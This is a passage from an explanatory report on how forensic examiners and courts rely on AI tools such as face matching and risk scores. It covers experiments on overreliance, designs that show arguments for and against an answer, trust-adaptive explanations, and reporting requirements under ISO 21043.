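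When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it about which ingredient to remove 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the three slower designs combined. They picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the slower designs and 49 percent for people who had no AI. Slowing people down therefore prevented only some of the harm. Across all the meals, whether the AI was right or wrong, people using the slower designs were no more accurate than those who saw the suggestion immediately. None of the three slower designs was significantly better than the others.

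Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Their evidence is mostly that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. Average trust did not differ significantly between the slower designs (3.7 out of 5) and the immediate one (3.9), and neither did how much people wanted to use the system. People did find the slower designs significantly more complex. A laboratory should therefore expect some complaints, and should not choose a design because its examiners prefer it.

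Judging first does not fully protect experts from wrong labels. The professionals in Ng's face-matching experiment judged every pair before seeing its label, and they still changed some correct answers to match a wrong label. We can't tell from this experiment whether judging first helped, because everyone worked in the same order.

In court, a record of what a person concluded before seeing the software's output may be more valuable than any improvement in accuracy. The judge in *Loomis* said that the sentence would have been the same without the COMPAS scores, and nobody could check. If the judge had written down a provisional sentence before opening the report, others could have compared the two. Similarly, the defence could learn from a forensic examiner's notes that the conclusion changed from "inconclusive" to "match" after the software gave its answer.

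This safeguard works less well when the software searches a database, because the software has already selected the face the examiner will look at. The laboratory can still hide the candidate's rank, similarity score and heat map until the examiner has recorded a conclusion.

### Showing reasons for and against

An AI's explanation usually gives reasons to accept its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people judge answers better if they also see reasons to reject them. They recruited 125 high-school graduates to assess answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each assessed eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

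Participants saw the answer alone or with one of four additions: the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. The results, in percent, were:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 47.3 |
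| **Full reasoning** | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 41.9 |
| **Summary of reasoning** | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 43.6 |
| **Argument for** | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 43.9 |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 40.9 |

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lowest when people saw arguments for and against the answer. This condition also tied with the full reasoning for the most correct judgments. By Palod and colleagues' own figures, all four kinds of explanation reduced false trust below the level for the answer alone, although they say only arguments for and against did. That condition stands out because people accepted the fewest wrong answers. The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

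The advantage is small and could easily have arisen by chance. Each group assessed about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2 to 46.9 percent represents about seven answers. It also may not extend to experts. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged correctly 80 percent of the time with the answer alone and 62 percent with arguments for and against. These groups were also small, but the result is a reason to test the design on examiners before adopting it.

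A different model wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so none of them described how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer. Yet 83 percent of the time, participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57 percent for DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning. A laboratory that uses such arguments should therefore label them as arguments about the case, not as explanations of how the AI reached its answer.

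The arguments also have to be specific. In the study's example, the argument against a correct answer mostly listed mistakes that someone might make in that type of calculation. The equivalent for a face comparison would be a warning that lighting can distort features, which is true of nearly every photograph. An examiner could check a more specific claim, such as "The left ear has an attached lobe in one image and a free lobe in the other."

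### Adapting explanations to trust

People may stop paying attention to counter-arguments if they read one with every case. *Adjust for Trust* tested showing one only when it seemed most necessary. Participants each solved 30 problems and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after every one. The next answer came with reasons to believe it if the last rating was below 5, and with reasons to doubt it if the rating was above 8.

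The study included doctors as well as lay people, and the doctors' mistakes depended on how much they trusted the AI. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent when it was higher. The adapted explanations reduced both kinds of mistake, although there were only 20 doctors in each condition.

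In a further experiment, lay people answered science questions with help from a real language model. Adapted explanations cut the share of right answers they rejected from 65 to 44 percent when they distrusted the model, and the share of wrong answers they accepted from 56 to 42 percent when they trusted it highly. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced overreliance among people with high trust. Counter-arguments shown with every answer helped less than adapted ones. Palod and colleagues' participants saw only eight problems, too few to show whether the benefit would last.

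Courts and laboratories would struggle to use this method. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, so they could adjust their trust to the AI's record, whereas an examiner may never learn whether a match was correct. Users would also have to rate their trust after each case, because attempts to infer it from behaviour were not accurate enough. And two examiners could see opposite arguments about the same pair of photographs, so the laboratory would have to save what each of them saw and give it to the defence.

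### Reporting and forensic standards

The examiner's report should say what the explanation is, how faithful it was in tests and what it cannot show. For a match between two poor images in the earlier example, it might read:

> A separate program added the coloured areas after the comparison to show its estimate of which parts of the photographs raised the similarity score. In tests on 200 comparisons of similarly poor images, 40 of its maps did not accurately show those parts. The map does not show how likely it is that the photographs are of the same person.

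Naming the explanation method is not enough. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, say that a forensic explanation must be faithful, reproducible and understandable to experts in the field, and that SHAP meets all three requirements. For their type of model, software can calculate SHAP values exactly, which makes them reproducible. But Bilodeau and colleagues showed that even exact values may not reveal how the output would change if an input changed.

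Forensic standards already include some of these safeguards. ISO 21043, a new international standard, has parts on vocabulary, the handling of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. According to ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), the requirements on interpretation apply whether an opinion comes directly from human judgment or through a statistical model. The summary in iTeh's *EN ISO 21043-4:2025* (2025) lists validation and cognitive bias among the subjects covered.

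*Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting*, a statement by the board of the Forensic Anthropology Society of Europe, says that the standard sets out the likelihood-ratio approach. A heat map cannot supply a likelihood ratio, because it shows where two faces look alike but not how rare that likeness is among different people. The statement also advises experts to address significant limitations without listing every possible source of uncertainty. If an explanation is wrong one time in five, that is surely a significant limitation.

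Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025), in *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, favour methods that laboratories have validated under casework conditions. This is their own approach to meeting the standard, but it gives laboratories a reason to test heat maps on security footage instead of passport photographs. Laboratories face little outside pressure to comply so far. The review *Animal Species and Identity Testing* reports that no accrediting body yet assesses laboratories against ISO 21043, and that accredited laboratories usually work under ISO 17025, an older and more general standard.

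In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code requires laboratories to validate the methods it covers. In the United States, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC) keeps a registry of recommended standards, which laboratories generally adopt by choice. Validation usually means checking conclusions, so a lawyer who hears that a laboratory has validated its software should ask whether anyone also tested its explanations.

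A statement of fidelity may not help someone who reads it alone very much, just as accuracy figures did little to help people in Kokje and colleagues' experiment. It is more useful to the opposing side, because a defence lawyer who reads that 40 of 200 maps were unfaithful can ask the examiner whether the conclusion would hold without the map.
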